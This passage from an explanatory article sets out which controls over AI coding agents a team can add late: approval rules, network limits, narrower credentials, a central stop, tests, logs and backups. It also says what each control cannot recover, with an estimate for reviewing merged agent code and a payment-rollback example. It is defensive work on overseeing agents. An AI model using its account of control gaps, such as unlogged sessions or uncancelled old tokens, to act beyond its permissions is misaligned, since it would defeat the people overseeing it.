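Some controls work almost as well when a team adds them after its agents have started work. Others protect future work but can't recover what the team has already lost.

| What the team lacks | Can it add this late? | What it may not recover |
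|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | Yes, starting with the next change | Earlier changes may contain faults nobody looked for |
| Network limits | Yes, though some jobs may stop working | Information that has already left the company |
| Narrower credentials | Yes, if it also cancels the old ones | Whatever agents did with the old ones |
| A central stop | Yes, if all agents depend on one service | Actions that finished before the stop |
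| Good tests | Yes, but often slowly | The original intention behind unclear code |
| Records of agents' work | Only for new sessions | Most details of earlier sessions |
| Understanding of unreviewed code | Only if people read it | The time that reading takes |
| Deleted data | Only if an earlier backup exists | Everything since the last backup |

An approval rule is usually the easiest to add because all code passes through the same repository. An administrator can change one setting, and it applies to every agent and developer the same day. But reviewers later have more work.

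Network limits take longer because nobody knows exactly which connections existing jobs need. Blocking everything at once stops useful work, while a team that goes job by job, as OpenAI did after July, may overlook a gap like the DNS mistake. A practical compromise is to record connections for a week or two, allow the ones that look necessary and block the rest. This carries some risk during the recording period, and the team could approve a harmful connection that an agent already uses.

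New credentials help only if the company also finds and cancels the old ones, such as the token at PocketOS. Teams are reluctant to do this because it can break scripts that depend on the old tokens, but it is worthwhile.

Records are different because a log that nobody kept can't be recreated. Git doesn't preserve the task someone gave the agent, the commands it ran or the permissions it had. The coding tool may have saved some of this on the developer's laptop, but Coder points out that a company has no audit trail of its own for agents that run there.

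Logging and separate backups are the controls most worth having before the first agent starts. They don't require the team to predict what agents will do, and they don't slow the agents much. Detailed approval rules can more safely wait until the team has seen which mistakes are common, as long as the agents can't reach anything valuable in the meantime.

A team can still learn to understand code it never reviewed, but it has to read that code; adding a rule is not enough. If it merged 2,000 agent pull requests without reading them, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's working time. Reading only the code still in use would take less time. But old code often takes longer to review than new code, because the person who requested it may have forgotten why or left the company.

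Data can be the hardest to repair. Kagai points out that restoring the previous version of a payment service doesn't reverse payments already made. If a faulty release charges 1,000 customers twice, a rollback prevents further double charges, but the company still has to find those customers and refund them. To do that, it needs payment records from before anyone noticed the fault.
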